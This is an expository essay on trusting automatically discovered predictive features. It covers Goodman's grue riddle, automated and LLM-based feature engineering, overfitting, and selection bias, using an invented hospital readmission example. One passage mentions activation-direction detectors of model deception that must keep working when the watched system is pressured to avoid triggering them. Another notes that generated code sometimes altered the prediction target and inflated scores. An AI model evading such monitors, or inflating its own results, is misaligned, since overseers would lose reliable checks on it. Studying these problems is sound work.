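# Whether automatically discovered features that predict well can be trusted without explanation

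## What it means to trust a feature nobody can explain

In statistics and machine learning, a feature is a quantity computed from data and used to predict something else. A hospital might predict which patients will fall ill again from features such as age or the ratio of two blood values. In a table of data, each row is a case and each column is a feature. The word has a second sense for neural networks, which are programs that turn an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The intermediate numbers a network computes along the way are called activations. A feature in this sense is a direction among the activations, which means it gives each activation a fixed weight. Its value is the weighted sum w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ, where a₁ to aₙ are the activations. The two senses are closely related, because anyone can add this sum to a table as a new column and use it as they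 would use age.

Traditionally, a person proposes a feature because they have some reason to expect it to be related to the outcome. Automatic discovery doesn't require such a reason. Software generates thousands of candidates, either by combining existing columns or by training a network that forms its own internal quantities, and keeps the ones that predict the outcome. The features it keeps are often opaque, meaning that nobody can state what they measure or why they are related to the outcome. Whether to trust an opaque feature depends on its use, because a feature that is safe for one purpose can be dangerous for another.

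### An invented hospital, and how to score a feature

A hypothetical hospital has records of 1,000 patients, 150 of whom came back within 30 days of going home, and wants to predict such readmissions. Software generates 2,000 features from the records. The best single predictor is the longest gap between two laboratory orders during the stay, divided by the spread of the minutes past the hour at which staff entered the orders. A doctor would be unlikely to think of this feature. It might reflect how worried the staff were about a patient, how busy the ward was, or a quirk of the ordering software, or it might have predicted well by luck.

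Luck is the easiest of these to check. Among 2,000 features, some will fit any given group of patients by chance, so the hospital must test the chosen feature on patients it didn't use to choose it. It uses the records of, say, 800 patients as training data to build the features, choose among them and fit the model. The other 200 are held-out data, which it uses only to measure performance.

Cross-validation makes fuller use of the 800 patients. The hospital splits them into five groups of 160, builds the model on four groups, and scores it on the fifth. It repeats this until each group has been the test group, then averages the five scores. Each patient is therefore tested once, with a model built without that patient's data. The hospital has to choose the features afresh in each round, using only the four groups the model is built on, or the test group will already have influenced the choice.

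Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, can mislead badly when the outcome is rare. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, gives the example of a disease that 2% of patients have. A model that almost never reports the disease will nearly always be right, whether or not its output is related to who is ill. A common alternative is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly drawn positive case gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose the held-out group contains 30 patients who were readmitted and 170 who were not. That makes 30 × 170 = 5,100 pairs, and if the ordering-times feature ranks the readmitted patient higher in 3,774 of them, its AUC is 0.74. With only 30 readmissions, this figure is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction, but it is still well above 0.5.

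The AUC depends only on the order in which a feature ranks the cases. The feature's units and meaning don't affect it, so it is computed the same way for a patient's age as for a ratio of gaps to minutes.

### Three things that people call explanation

The hospital can explain completely how its feature is calculated. The formula fits on one line, and a clerk could work it out by hand for any patient. Yet nobody would say they understand the feature, because the formula gives the answer to only one of the several questions an explanation can address.

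Philosophers have mostly approached this question by asking in what ways a method can be opaque. Doboszewski and Elder review that work in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) to decide whether astronomers may use machine learning to reconstruct images of black holes. They begin with Paul Humphreys, who in 2004 called many computer simulations opaque because nobody can inspect most of the steps between the start and the result. Eric Winsberg later described a different kind of opacity in climate models, whose builders do not always know which parts of a model account for its successes and failures. Florian Boge distinguishes how a neural network learns from what it learns.

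For a single feature, three questions matter:

- What does it measure? The answer might be "how worried the night staff were".
- Why is that related to the outcome? Perhaps staff worry about patients who are getting worse, and patients who are getting worse tend to come back.
- How does the model compute it? Here the answer is a formula, or a trace through the layers of a network.

In practice, people can often answer one of these questions without being able to answer the others. For the ordering-times feature, the hospital can answer only the question about computation. A microscope user may know that the image shows a cell while knowing no optics, and Doboszewski and Elder cite Ian Hacking's discussion of microscopes for the point that people can come to trust an instrument without understanding how it works. Someone may also know what a feature measures but not why it predicts the outcome.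 If the odd ratio turned out to track the number of nights temporary staff covered the ward, the hospital would still have to find out whether those patients got worse care or were sicker to begin with.

The kind of explanation that matters for relying on a feature is an account of what it measures, why that is related to the outcome, or both. A record of the computation can help someone find such an account but is not one. An opaque feature, which nobody can explain, also differs from one that is kept secret. Doboszewski and Elder mention COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It is a black box to outsiders because its makers keep it private, though somebody could explain it.

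### Five uses

The least demanding use is to predict more cases from the same source. The hospital ranks next month's patients, on the same wards, with the same staff and software. This is safe only if the new patients come from the same population and routines as the held-out ones, and the held-out score is free of methodological errors. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of reliability is enough for trust. Doboszewski and Elder think users can establish it without looking inside the model, provided that other methods supply independent checks, while Vandenburgh thinks trust takes more than reliability.

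Predicting elsewhere is harder, because the relation between the feature and the outcome has to hold in the new place or period too. Vandenburgh's main example, based on 2021 work by DeGrave and colleagues, is a model that detects Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The images of patients with Covid come from one public collection and those of patients without it from another. The model does extremely well in tests, partly because it has learned differences between the collections that have nothing to do with the disease, such as the amount of space above a patient's shoulders. Testing it on held-out images from the same two collections doesn't reveal the problem. In a clinic that takes all its X-rays the same way, those differences no longer separate patients with Covid from patients without it.

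A feature is useful for choosing an intervention only if changing what it measures changes the outcome. A feature can predict very well without meeting this condition. If the hospital ordered its staff to request tests on a fixed schedule, the feature's value would change for every patient, but there is no reason to think this would cause or prevent any readmissions.

A feature can also become a training target, when people reward someone or adjust a program for raising or lowering its value. The feature then has to keep tracking the quality it stands for, even when this pressure pushes it to values that no past case had. If the hospital paid its wards a bonus for low scores, the easiest way to earn it would be to change when people type in their orders. Training a neural network to raise a score creates the same pressure without any intention to cheat, because training strengthens whatever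 raises the score.

The last use is to detect misbehaviour. An auditor watches for a pattern that marks falsified records, or a developer watches a direction in a model's activations that is supposed to mark deception. The feature has to respond to kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has labelled yet, and keep responding when the person or system being watched comes under pressure to avoid triggering it. Failures are also hard to notice. A hospital can tell within 30 days whether a readmission forecast was wrong, but a detector that misses misbehaviour gives the same output as one with nothing to detect.

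The order is only rough, because a feature with a real causal link to readmission in one hospital could still predict poorly in another where a different cause dominates. But a good held-out score is direct evidence only for the least demanding of these uses.

### Why fitting the past does not settle the future

A feature does not earn trust merely by fitting every case so far, even if the cases number in the millions. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* presents his argument as starting from two observations. This piece of copper conducts electricity, which is some evidence that all copper does. This man in the room is a third son, which is no evidence that every man in the room is. The sentences have the same form, so the difference must lie in their predicates, that is, the properties they ascribe.

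Goodman then defined a predicate, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before some future moment t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue fit the past evidence equally well. But the first hypothesis implies that the first emerald newly examined after t will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. One can define infinitely many predicates like grue.

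Held-out data do not help, because the held-out emeralds also come from before t. The same construction works for the hospital's feature, f. Suppose new ordering software arrives in January, and define g as equal to f for patients who go home before January and to −f for those who go home later. On all 1,000 patients, f and g have identical scores by every method described above. After January, if f keeps its AUC of 0.74, g drops to 0.26. An analyst would reject g because of the date in its formula, but an opaque feature can behave like g without containing a date. If the ordering-times ratio predicts well because of the old software, its relation to readmission may vanish or reverse in January, and nothing in the past data would distinguish it from a feature that predicts well because of the patients' health.

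The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed something like a ban on predicates that refer to particular times, which would exclude "grue" but keep "green". Goodman replied that which predicate mentions a date depends on which words are basic in the language. He defined "bleen" as blue if examined before t, and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define green as "grue if examined before t, otherwise bleen", so for them green would be the predicate with a date in it. The same problem affects software that prefers short formulas, because which formulas are short depends on the columns it was given.

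Goodman called the predicates that can support predictions "projectible", and he thought their track record distinguishes them from other predicates. People have used "green" in successful predictions many times and "grue" never, so "green" is better entrenched. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, the one with the better entrenched predicates overrides the other. By his definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a hypothesis is projectible if it has support, has met no counterexample, still has untested cases, and overrides every hypothesis that conflicts with it. He called two conflicting hypotheses "nonprojectible" if both have support and neither overrides the other. Machine-made features tend to fall into this category. Two of the hospital's 2,000 columns may match for every past patient and differ for the next one, and neither has a history of use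 that would favor it over the other.

W. V. Quine, a colleague of Goodman's, gave a different reply. In *Natural Kinds* (1969), he connected the riddle to "an innate flair that we have for natural kinds", meaning groups of things that really belong together. On this view, as Hatef (2024) summarizes it in *Projectibility and Science*, a projectible predicate is true of all and only the members of a kind, and people expect the next emerald to be green because green things resemble one another. Quine thought that evolution had tuned this sense of resemblance, because creatures whose inductions always go wrong have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing" (quoted in Sankey's *Induction and Natural Kinds Revisited*, 2021). He also thought that the sense improves as standards of similarity from scientific theory gradually replace the animal ones, in a passage included in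 Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012).

The reply is circular, as Quine knew. The theory of evolution rests on induction, so it cannot be what first justifies induction. Hatef raises the same difficulty for anyone who hopes that science will eventually sort good predicates from bad, since some of that sorting must be done before science can begin. This did not trouble Quine, who thought there was no philosophy prior to science that could justify it. That is probably the right attitude for someone with a practical decision to make, and the riddle applies to age and blood pressure as much as to opaque features. But it does show that we always choose between rival features on some basis other than fit. For familiar features, that basis is past use, perceived similarity and theory, all of which an opaque feature lacks.

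Hatef's examples from the history of science suggest how much background knowledge matters. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron on a fairly small number of oil drops and drew a conclusion about all electrons. Erwin Chargaff studied nine organisms and stated rules about the composition of DNA in all organisms. Hilary Kornblith argues that such inferences can succeed because a tiny sample is enough when the population is uniform in the relevant respect. One piece of copper is enough to test the conductivity of copper, but only if we know that all copper is alike in this respect. Without some idea of what the ordering-times feature measures, the hospital has no grounds for treating its 1,000 patients as a sample of any population beyond its own wards.

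The feature may still be a good one. Sankey argues that induction works because the world contains natural kinds whose members share essential properties, and that this fact, rather than anyone's argument for it, makes an induction reliable. If he is right, software could find a feature that tracks a real kind before any person has a word for it, and predictions from that feature would still hold up. Stathis Psillos objected to an earlier version of this view that the existence of kinds does not help anyone pick good inductions without an independent way of telling them from bad ones. The hospital has this problem, because it would see an AUC of 0.74 on past patients whether the induction is good or bad. To tell the cases apart, it needs either an account of what the feature measures or patients for whom the rival readings of the feature give different predictions, such as those of another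 hospital with different ordering software.

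## Generating candidate features by machine

The way software makes a feature partly determines how hard it is to say what the feature measures. Some programs apply a fixed list of operations to the columns of a table. Others evolve formulas by trial and error, or use a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text) to write the calculation as computer code. A person could read the calculation that any of these methods produces, but the calculations vary in length and in whether their parts correspond to anything people have a word for.

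### Fixed operations on linked tables

Max Kanter and Kalyan Veeramachaneni began developing Deep Feature Synthesis at MIT in 2014. The method takes several linked tables as input. A hospital might have tables of patients, stays and laboratory orders, with each order linked to a stay and each stay to a patient. The software then applies two kinds of operation. A transformation computes a new column from other columns of the same table, for example by extracting the minute past the hour from the time of an order. An aggregation summarizes all the rows that belong to one row of another table, for example by averaging the results of all the tests in a stay. The software can use the output of one operation as the input of the next, several layers deep. The result is a single wide table with one row for each case.

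The ordering-times feature from the invented hospital could have come about this way. A transformation computes the time since the previous order, and an aggregation takes the longest such gap in each stay. Another transformation extracts the minute past the hour, and another aggregation computes how widely those minutes vary. A final transformation divides the longest gap by the spread of the minutes. An analyst might use any of these steps, but the combination is strange.

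*Deep Feature Synthesis* (KDnuggets, 2018), written by the method's developer, says that the method generates many of the features a human data scientist would create. In early tests, a system built on the method beat most human entrants in two of three data science competitions and reached 94% of the best score in the third. A feature with one layer can usually be described in a plain phrase, such as "the average test result during the stay". With three or four layers, someone can still follow the calculation but may be unable to say what it measures.

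### How quickly the candidates multiply

Suppose the hospital's dataset has only three columns: the patient's age, the number of days in hospital, and the ward. In each round, the software computes the ratio of every pair of numerical columns in both orders, the difference between every pair, and the average of each numerical column over all patients on the same ward. The table lists every feature the first round produces, with values for an 80-year-old who stayed 4 days on a ward where the average patient is 72 and stays 6 days.

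| New feature | Value | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|
| age ÷ days | 20 | unclear |
| days ÷ age | 0.05 | unclear |
| age − days | 76 | unclear |
| average age on the ward | 72 | how old the ward's patients tend to be |
| average days on the ward | 6 | how long the ward keeps its patients |

The second round starts with seven numerical columns, the two original ones and the five new ones. They yield 7 × 6 = 42 ratios, 21 differences and 7 ward averages, which makes 70 features, 5 of them repeats from the first round. In general, n numerical columns and one grouping column yield n(n − 1) + n(n − 1)/2 + n features per round. The table grows from 2 numerical columns to 7, then 72, then 7,742, and a fourth round would take it to about 90 million. Somewhat fewer of these columns are distinct, because age ÷ (age ÷ days), for example, equals days. But real tables are also wider, and one with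 20 numerical columns would yield 590 features in the first round and more than half a million in the second.

The second round contains the best feature so far, days minus the average days on the ward. For this patient it is −2 because the stay was two days shorter than the ward's average, and a doctor would see at once why that might matter. The same round also contains (age ÷ days) minus the average age on the ward, which is −52 and has no clear meaning. Deeper searches produce more features of both kinds, but the number of uninterpretable ones grows much faster.

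Software can discard weak features after each round or wait until the end. *A Survey of Open Source Automation Tools for Data Science Predictions* (2022) notes that discarding early can save time but can also keep the software from finding the most informative features. If the hospital's software dropped the average stay on the ward because it predicted poorly by itself, the second round could not subtract it from the patient's own stay.

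Generating all the candidate features before selecting among them can be slow. *The autofeat Python Library for Automated Feature Engineering and Selection* (2019) describes a program that generates non-linear combinations of the columns, selects among them, and fits a simple linear model to the selected features. In *LLM-FE* (2025), Abhyankar, Shojaee and Reddy ran it on 19 datasets, and it exceeded their 12-hour limit on 8 of them. The user can control the size of the search by choosing the operations and the number of steps. But *How Usable is Automated Feature Engineering for Tabular Data?* (2025) does not count the program as fully automatic, because it does not meet the review's requirements for limiting computing resources.

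### Breeding formulas

Genetic programming avoids listing every combination. It treats a formula as a tree, so that (a − b) ÷ c has the division at the top, with the subtraction on one branch and c on the other. The software starts with perhaps 300 random formulas and scores each by how well it helps a model predict the outcome. It keeps the better ones and makes new formulas from them by mutation, which replaces a randomly chosen part of a formula, and crossover, which swaps branches between two formulas. For example, crossover could swap the bracketed parts of (age − average age on the ward) ÷ days and (days − average days on the ward) × age. One of the resulting formulas is (days − average days on the ward) ÷ days, the share of the stay that exceeds the ward's average. The software scores the new formulas and repeats the cycle for many generations.

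An evolutionary search can reach deep formulas without building all the shallower ones first. The formulas tend to grow because useless branches often survive if they don't worsen the score, so users usually add a penalty for length. A short winning formula may be as readable as one a person would write, but a long one can be impossible to understand. With 300 formulas per generation and 50 generations, the software tests up to 15,000 formulas on the same data, and someone who sees only the winner cannot tell how many others it beat.

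### Features written by language models

Neither method uses the meaning of the columns. The name "glucose" in a table about diabetes gives an analyst an idea of what to try, but a fixed list of operations treats glucose like any other number. *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science* (Hollmann, 2023) introduced CAAFE, which prompts a language model with a description of the dataset. The model writes code for a new feature and explains it in words, the software tests the feature, and the cycle repeats. CAAFE improved predictions on 11 of 14 datasets and raised the average AUC from 0.798 to 0.822. Switching from logistic regression to a random forest, a more flexible type of model, produced a similar gain on the same datasets.

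CAAFE refines one set of features at a time. LLM-FE, which Abhyankar and colleagues last revised in May 2026, adds a memory of earlier attempts:

1. The software writes a prompt with the task, the names and descriptions of the columns, a few rows of data turned into sentences, and some of the best programs from earlier rounds.
2. The language model writes three new programs, each of which adds features to the table.
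3. The software runs the programs and discards any that crash or take longer than 30 seconds.
4. It trains a prediction model with the new features on one part of the training data and scores it on another part, the validation data.
5. It stores the programs that beat their predecessors in one of three separate collections, and picks one collection to draw on for the next prompt.

Keeping the collections separate makes it less likely that the whole search settles on variants of one idea. After 20 samples from the language model, the software returns the program with the highest validation score. The procedure resembles genetic programming, except that the language model writes variations and combinations of the earlier programs in its prompt, instead of a fixed rule mutating formulas or swapping their branches. *SymboLLM-FE* (2026), a newer system, connects a language model to a search over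 mathematical formulas.

Abhyankar and colleagues compared LLM-FE with five other methods, and with adding no features at all, on 19 classification datasets. LLM-FE had the best average rank, 1.42, followed by CAAFE at 3.47. Most of the gains in accuracy were small. The average was 1.8 percentage points, but two datasets account for two-thirds of the total. In one, the task is to predict which way a balance tips, which depends on weight times distance on each side. The other concerns positions in a board game. In both, a known rule determines the answer, so one good formula can capture most of it. On the other 17 datasets the average gain was about 0.7 points, and for most of the smaller datasets that is less than the variation between random splits of the data. No such rule determines who returns to hospital, so the hospital should expect a gain closer to 0.7 points.

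### Too many simple features

Language models also favor a narrow range of calculations. In *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features for Tabular Data*, Küken, Purucker and Hutter (2024) had four models propose features for 27 datasets. For each feature, the model chose one of 21 operations and one or two columns to apply it to. For comparison, they used OpenFE, a program that generates every candidate its operations allow and then prunes them. Multiplication made up 32% of GPT-4o-mini's choices. Five of the 21 operations made up 94%, and four of those five were basic arithmetic. GPT-4o-mini never chose the average within a group, the operation behind the ward averages above. OpenFE's most common choice, at 13%, was a rank within a group.

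On average, the features from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-1.5-flash also lowered the AUC. GPT-4o-mini's features improved it on 10 of the 27 datasets and Gemini-1.5-flash's on 6, while OpenFE's improved it on 21. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, used more complex operations, and their features improved the AUC slightly on average. When Küken and colleagues replaced the names of the operations with numbers, the preference for simple operations disappeared, so it came from the names and descriptions in the prompt and not from the order in which the prompt listed them.

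Later work supports the finding about simple prompting but suggests a way around the limitation. Abhyankar and colleagues found that CAAFE also relied heavily on multiplication and division, whereas about 45% of LLM-FE's features were complex by Küken and colleagues' definition. LLM-FE prompts the language model for complex features, tests features repeatedly and keeps those that help. Later results give less support to the ranking of OpenFE above language models. *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Data* (2026) reports that on 13 datasets, methods using GPT-4o generally did better than OpenFE. All of these comparisons used language models that are now several generations old, so they are better evidence about the design of the search than about what current models would propose.

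### Gains that shrink under stricter tests

The most thorough comparison so far is *LATTEArena* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It breaks 15 published methods into their components and rebuilds them as 24 configurations that share the same software, so that no method can win merely because it has a better final filter. It tests these configurations on 16 datasets chosen to be difficult, with six random splits of each.

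They measured each gain three times: on the validation data that guided the search, on separate test data with the same prediction model, and on test data with an AutoML system, which automatically trains and combines many kinds of model. The table gives the average accuracy gains, in percentage points, on the nine smaller classification datasets.

| Method | Validation data | Test data | Test data, AutoML |
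|---|---|---|---|
| autofeat (no language model) | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| One formula after another, each kept if it helps | 2.74 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Repeated refinement of formulas | 3.55 | 0.73 | −0.32 |
| Evolving a population of formulas | 3.23 | 0.86 | 0.12 |

Repeated refinement had the highest validation gain, but four-fifths of that gain disappeared on new data. The search had fitted chance patterns in the validation cases, and the more effectively a method raises the validation score, the more it can overfit in this way. On two larger datasets, with more than 100,000 rows each, the same method gained 2.4 points on validation data and 2.5 on test data, so none of the gain was lost. The hospital has 1,000 patients, so it should expect a loss like the one in the table.

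The gains shrink again with AutoML, for a different reason. A feature calculated from existing columns adds no information about a patient. It can only make a pattern easier for the model to find, and a stronger model may find the pattern anyway. With AutoML, 14 of the 22 language-model configurations in this comparison lowered accuracy on average, and the largest gain came from autofeat, which uses no language model. The differences are fractions of a point, so the order of the methods means little. But because they are so small, anyone deciding whether to rely on an opaque feature could first run a simple check by training a strong model with and without it. If the score barely changes, the hospital can drop the feature without deciding whether to trust it.

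Hao and colleagues also found reasons to use language models. Most configurations needed only about a tenth of autofeat's running time. Code can also express rules that are awkward to write as a formula. On a dataset of poker hands, simple prompting for code raised a random forest's accuracy by 26 points, to almost 100%. But code failed to run more often than formulas did, and somebody has to read it before trusting any number it produces, because in some cases the generated program altered the column that the model was supposed to predict, which inflates the score.

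### Datasets the language model has already seen

Researchers mostly test these systems on public datasets, which may have been in a language model's training data. The model may then be able to reproduce rows of the table, including the outcomes of test cases. It may also repeat a feature that earlier analysts published after trying many on the same data. Either way, the test cases have influenced the choice of feature and are no longer held out, even if the researchers split the table correctly.

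Küken and colleagues tested for memorization by asking the models to complete rows and individual values from 35 datasets. They excluded the 8 datasets on which at least one model succeeded half the time or more. Abhyankar and colleagues instead ran LLM-FE on five datasets that GPT-3.5 was unlikely to have seen. Accuracy rose by 0 to 0.5 points, compared with an average of 1.8 on their main collection. Memorization may not explain the difference, since the main collection contains the balance and board-game datasets. But for a hospital whose records have never been public, the results on those five datasets are the better guide.

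### Why the accompanying reason is only a proposal

CAAFE and its successors can generate a reason for each feature. For the hospital, a language model might generate a feature that measures the share of laboratory orders staff placed between midnight and 5 a.m., with the explanation that orders at night indicate an unstable patient. The explanation is plausible and the feature might predict readmission well, but staff on some wards draw blood before dawn so that the results are ready for the morning round, and there the feature would mostly measure the ward's routine.

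The language model writes the reason for a feature before anybody has tested it. In the format Küken and colleagues required, the reason comes before the operation and the columns. Features that fail therefore come with reasons too, and some that improved the validation score lowered the score on test data. Passing a test supports the claim that a feature predicts, but does not show that it predicts for the stated reason, because the night-orders feature would pass the same test if only the ward mattered. For safety-critical uses, Abhyankar and colleagues recommend treating the output of LLM-FE as "expert-reviewable hypotheses".

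The background knowledge behind the reasons can also be unreliable. In *Multi-level Diagnosis and Evaluation for Robust Tabular Feature Engineering*, Lim and Yoon (2025) asked six language models which columns in eight datasets matter most, whether a high value makes the outcome more or less likely, and which value best separates the classes. GPT-3.5-Turbo was good at picking out important columns but much worse at giving the direction of the effect. Longer descriptions of the columns sometimes made the answers worse, and on most datasets the choice of example cases in the prompt mattered more than their number. Their example of a bad feature is a rule that predicts diabetes when glucose is at most 100, although high glucose is the warning sign. A model's account of a column is weak evidence about that column if it changes with the examples in the prompt.

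Lim and Yoon then filtered the features. They used an existing system to generate ten sets, scored each against reference answers to the same questions, and kept the best three. Their largest relative gain was 10.5%, on a credit-risk dataset with only four labelled examples, where the AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.58. A plain logistic regression on the original columns already reached 0.57. On an income dataset, the filter lowered the AUC by one or two points. The reference answers came from correlations in the data, so the scores measure agreement with those correlations and, again, don't test the reasons for them.

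Still, a language model's knowledge makes its proposals better than ones made without it. Pietruszka, Borchmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Models Help Us Create Better Models?*, tested language models on writing feature code and found that success often required knowledge of the subject. When Abhyankar and colleagues removed the task description and renamed the columns C1, C2 and so on, LLM-FE's accuracy fell to 0.626 on a scale normalized to the full system, and its features became arbitrary, such as the square root of C1 times C3. Removing the repeated refinement instead lowered accuracy to 0.587, so testing the proposals contributed at least as much as the knowledge behind them. It therefore makes sense to use a plausible reason for a feature to decide whether to test it before others. In Goodman's terms, a language model that uses the column names tends to build on well-entrenched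 predicates, which gives its proposals a modest advantage over formulas that only fit the data.

### How far to search

Users of these methods must decide how many rounds, generations or prompts to allow. A wider search can find real patterns that a narrow one misses, as the second round did with the length of stay relative to the ward. It also makes it more likely that a meaningless feature will score well by chance. Suppose every candidate were meaningless and unrelated to the others, and the hospital scored them on its 800 training patients, 120 of whom returned, reversing any that ranked patients the wrong way round. The best of 72 candidates would typically have an AUC of about 0.58, and the best of 7,742 about 0.61.

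The wider search may be worth it for ranking next month's patients on the same wards, provided the hospital can test the chosen feature on enough patients whose records the search didn't use. If the feature must work in other hospitals or guide treatment, a short search over readable calculations is more attractive, because a doctor can at least ask why "two days shorter than usual for the ward" should matter elsewhere. In both cases, the hospital should record how many candidates the software tried, including those it discarded, because any correction for luck in the selection depends on that number.

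## Selecting features without mistaking luck for signal

If all 2,000 of the hospital's features were random numbers, about 100 would still pass the usual test of statistical significance. Every selection method has this problem, whether it scores features one at a time or in groups, so the hospital needs a way to tell how much of a good score is luck.

### Filters, wrappers and embedded methods

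Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, divide selection methods by whether the criterion depends on the prediction model. A filter uses a criterion that doesn't depend on the model. For example, the hospital could correlate each feature with readmission, coded as 1 or 0, and keep the 30 with the strongest correlations. This takes only 2,000 quick calculations, so analysts often use a filter first to narrow down thousands of candidates. But a filter that scores features separately misses those that help only in combination, and the average stay on a ward may be one of them.

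A wrapper trains the prediction model on different sets of features and keeps the set with the best score. The usual version, forward selection, tries each of the 2,000 features alone, keeps the best one, then tries adding each of the remaining 1,999, and so on. Choosing 30 features this way means training 59,565 models, or five times as many if five-fold cross-validation scores each one. A wrapper makes sense when there are few candidates or the model trains quickly, and when the features have to suit one particular model.

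Embedded methods select features while fitting the model. The best known is the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the size of its coefficients. For n patients and p features, it chooses the coefficients b₀, b₁, …, bₚ that minimize

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − b₀ − b₁xᵢ₁ − … − bₚxᵢₚ)² + λ(|b₁| + … + |bₚ|)

Here yᵢ is the outcome of patient i and xᵢⱼ is that patient's value of feature j. The sum of squares measures how badly the model fits, and λ sets the size of the penalty for using a feature. Analysts first rescale every feature to the same spread, as Carnegie Mellon University's *lecture 27* explains, because otherwise the penalty would depend on whether a column is in hours or days.

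The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, which removes those features from the model. When the features are uncorrelated and the outcome is rescaled too, each coefficient is the feature's correlation with the outcome, moved toward zero by λ, or exactly zero if the correlation is within λ of zero. With λ = 0.08, a feature that correlates at 0.11 gets a coefficient of 0.03, and one that correlates at 0.06 is removed. The lasso handles thousands of columns in one fit and is a good default for models that add up weighted features. For yes-or-no outcomes, software replaces the squared error with the error measure used in logistic regression.

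### What 2,000 useless features look like

Suppose the hospital fills 2,000 columns with random numbers and correlates each with readmission across all 1,000 patients. Every true correlation is zero, but the measured correlations vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.0316 for n = 1,000.

A feature's p-value is the chance that a useless feature would correlate with the outcome at least as strongly as this one does. By definition, 5% of useless features have a p-value below 0.05, so the hospital should expect 2,000 × 0.05 = 100 useless features below that threshold. Their correlations are above 0.062 or below −0.062, which is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero.

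On average, one useless feature in 2,000 will have a p-value below 1/2,000 = 0.0005, which corresponds to a correlation more than 3.48 standard deviations from zero. The strongest useless feature will therefore have a correlation of about 3.48 × 0.0316 = 0.11, or an AUC of about 0.59. Someone who saw only that feature and its p-value would think the evidence was strong. The lasso offers no protection by itself, since about 23 of the 2,000 columns would have correlations above 0.08 and survive the penalty in the example above.

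The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. It works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. If each useless feature has a chance of 0.05/2,000 = 0.000025 of passing, the chance that any of the 2,000 passes is at most 0.05. With 1,000 patients, a feature then needs a correlation of 0.133, which is 4.21 standard deviations from zero. The 0.05 limit holds even if the features are related to one another, as automatically generated features usually are.

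The correction also rejects many real features. One with a true correlation of 0.10 would pass only about one time in seven. An analyst who can tolerate some mistakes may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of useless features among those selected. If 60 features have p-values below 0.003, luck would account for about 2,000 × 0.003 = 6, so roughly a tenth of the 60 are useless. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg turned this reasoning into a standard procedure in 1995.

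### Freedman's experiment

In 1983, the statistician David Freedman simulated selecting features and then testing the resulting model on the same data. He generated 100 rows and 51 columns of random numbers, treating one column as the outcome and the other 50 as features. He fitted a regression to all 50 features, then fitted a second using only those with a p-value below 0.25. He ran this simulation 10 times. *Freedman's paradox* (Alexej, 2017) repeated it 1,000 times and got averages that match Freedman's theoretical estimates.

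| Average over 1,000 repetitions | All 50 features | Survivors only |
|---|---|---|
| F statistic | 1.05 | 3.28 |
| p-value of the whole model | 0.50 | 0.011 |
| Share of variance explained | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The F statistic compares what a model explains with what it leaves unexplained, allowing for the number of features, and is close to 1 when the features are useless. For the regression on all 50 features, it correctly indicates that they are useless. The second regression seems highly significant, although every number in the data is random. It explains less of the variance than the first, but it uses only about 12 features and explains more than the roughly 12% expected from that many useless features picked without looking at the outcome. The standard test assumes that the analyst chose the features in advance. Freedman concluded that an analyst with many unrelated variables and no prior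 hypothesis can easily end up with a model that seems to explain a great deal.

Selection also tends to exaggerate the strength of real features. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, simulated small datasets in which one feature had a true coefficient of 0.05. When a stepwise method selected this feature, its estimated coefficient averaged 0.168, more than three times the true value, because the method mostly selected it in datasets where chance had exaggerated its effect. In a separate simulation with 20 useless features, the method's 95% confidence intervals for the features it selected contained the true value only 41.9% of the time. Lukacs and colleagues recommend averaging over many models instead of trusting the best one, which raised that figure to about 95%. Even if the hospital's chosen feature is real, it will usually predict less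 well for new patients than for the patients used to select it.

### Selecting inside cross-validation

Cross-validation seems to solve this problem, because it scores each patient with a model built without that patient. It fails if the selection has already used everybody. The hospital could easily make this mistake by working in the following order:

1. Correlate all 2,000 features with readmission in the 800 training patients and keep the best 30.
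2. Split the 800 patients into five groups.
3. Fit a model with those 30 features on four groups, score it on the fifth, and repeat for each group.

By the third step, the patients in the fifth group have already helped choose the features. If all 2,000 features were random numbers, the cross-validated AUC would come out at roughly 0.8, which is better than the 0.74 of the ordering-times feature. The correct order puts the selection inside the loop:

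1. Split the 800 patients into five groups.
2. Correlate all 2,000 features with readmission in four groups only and keep the best 30.
3. Fit a model with those 30 features on the same four groups and score it on the fifth.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each group and average the scores.
5. Run the selection and fitting once more on all 800 patients to get the final model.

Selecting features separately in each of the five cross-validation rounds gives an AUC of about 0.5 on random numbers. The rounds will usually choose different features, which can confuse people who want a score for one particular list. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* explains that the cross-validated error describes the method of building models, not any one model it builds.

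Ambroise and McLachlan showed how much it matters in real data whether features are selected before or after the samples are split. One of their datasets records the activity of 2,000 genes in 62 samples of colon tissue, 40 from tumors and 22 normal. Other researchers had reported that two or three genes could classify such samples with very few errors. One group had chosen its genes using all its samples, then split them into training and test sets 200 times. When Ambroise and McLachlan also selected genes using all the samples, the cross-validated error fell to 6.5% with three genes, but it was about 15% when they repeated the selection in every round using only that round's training samples.

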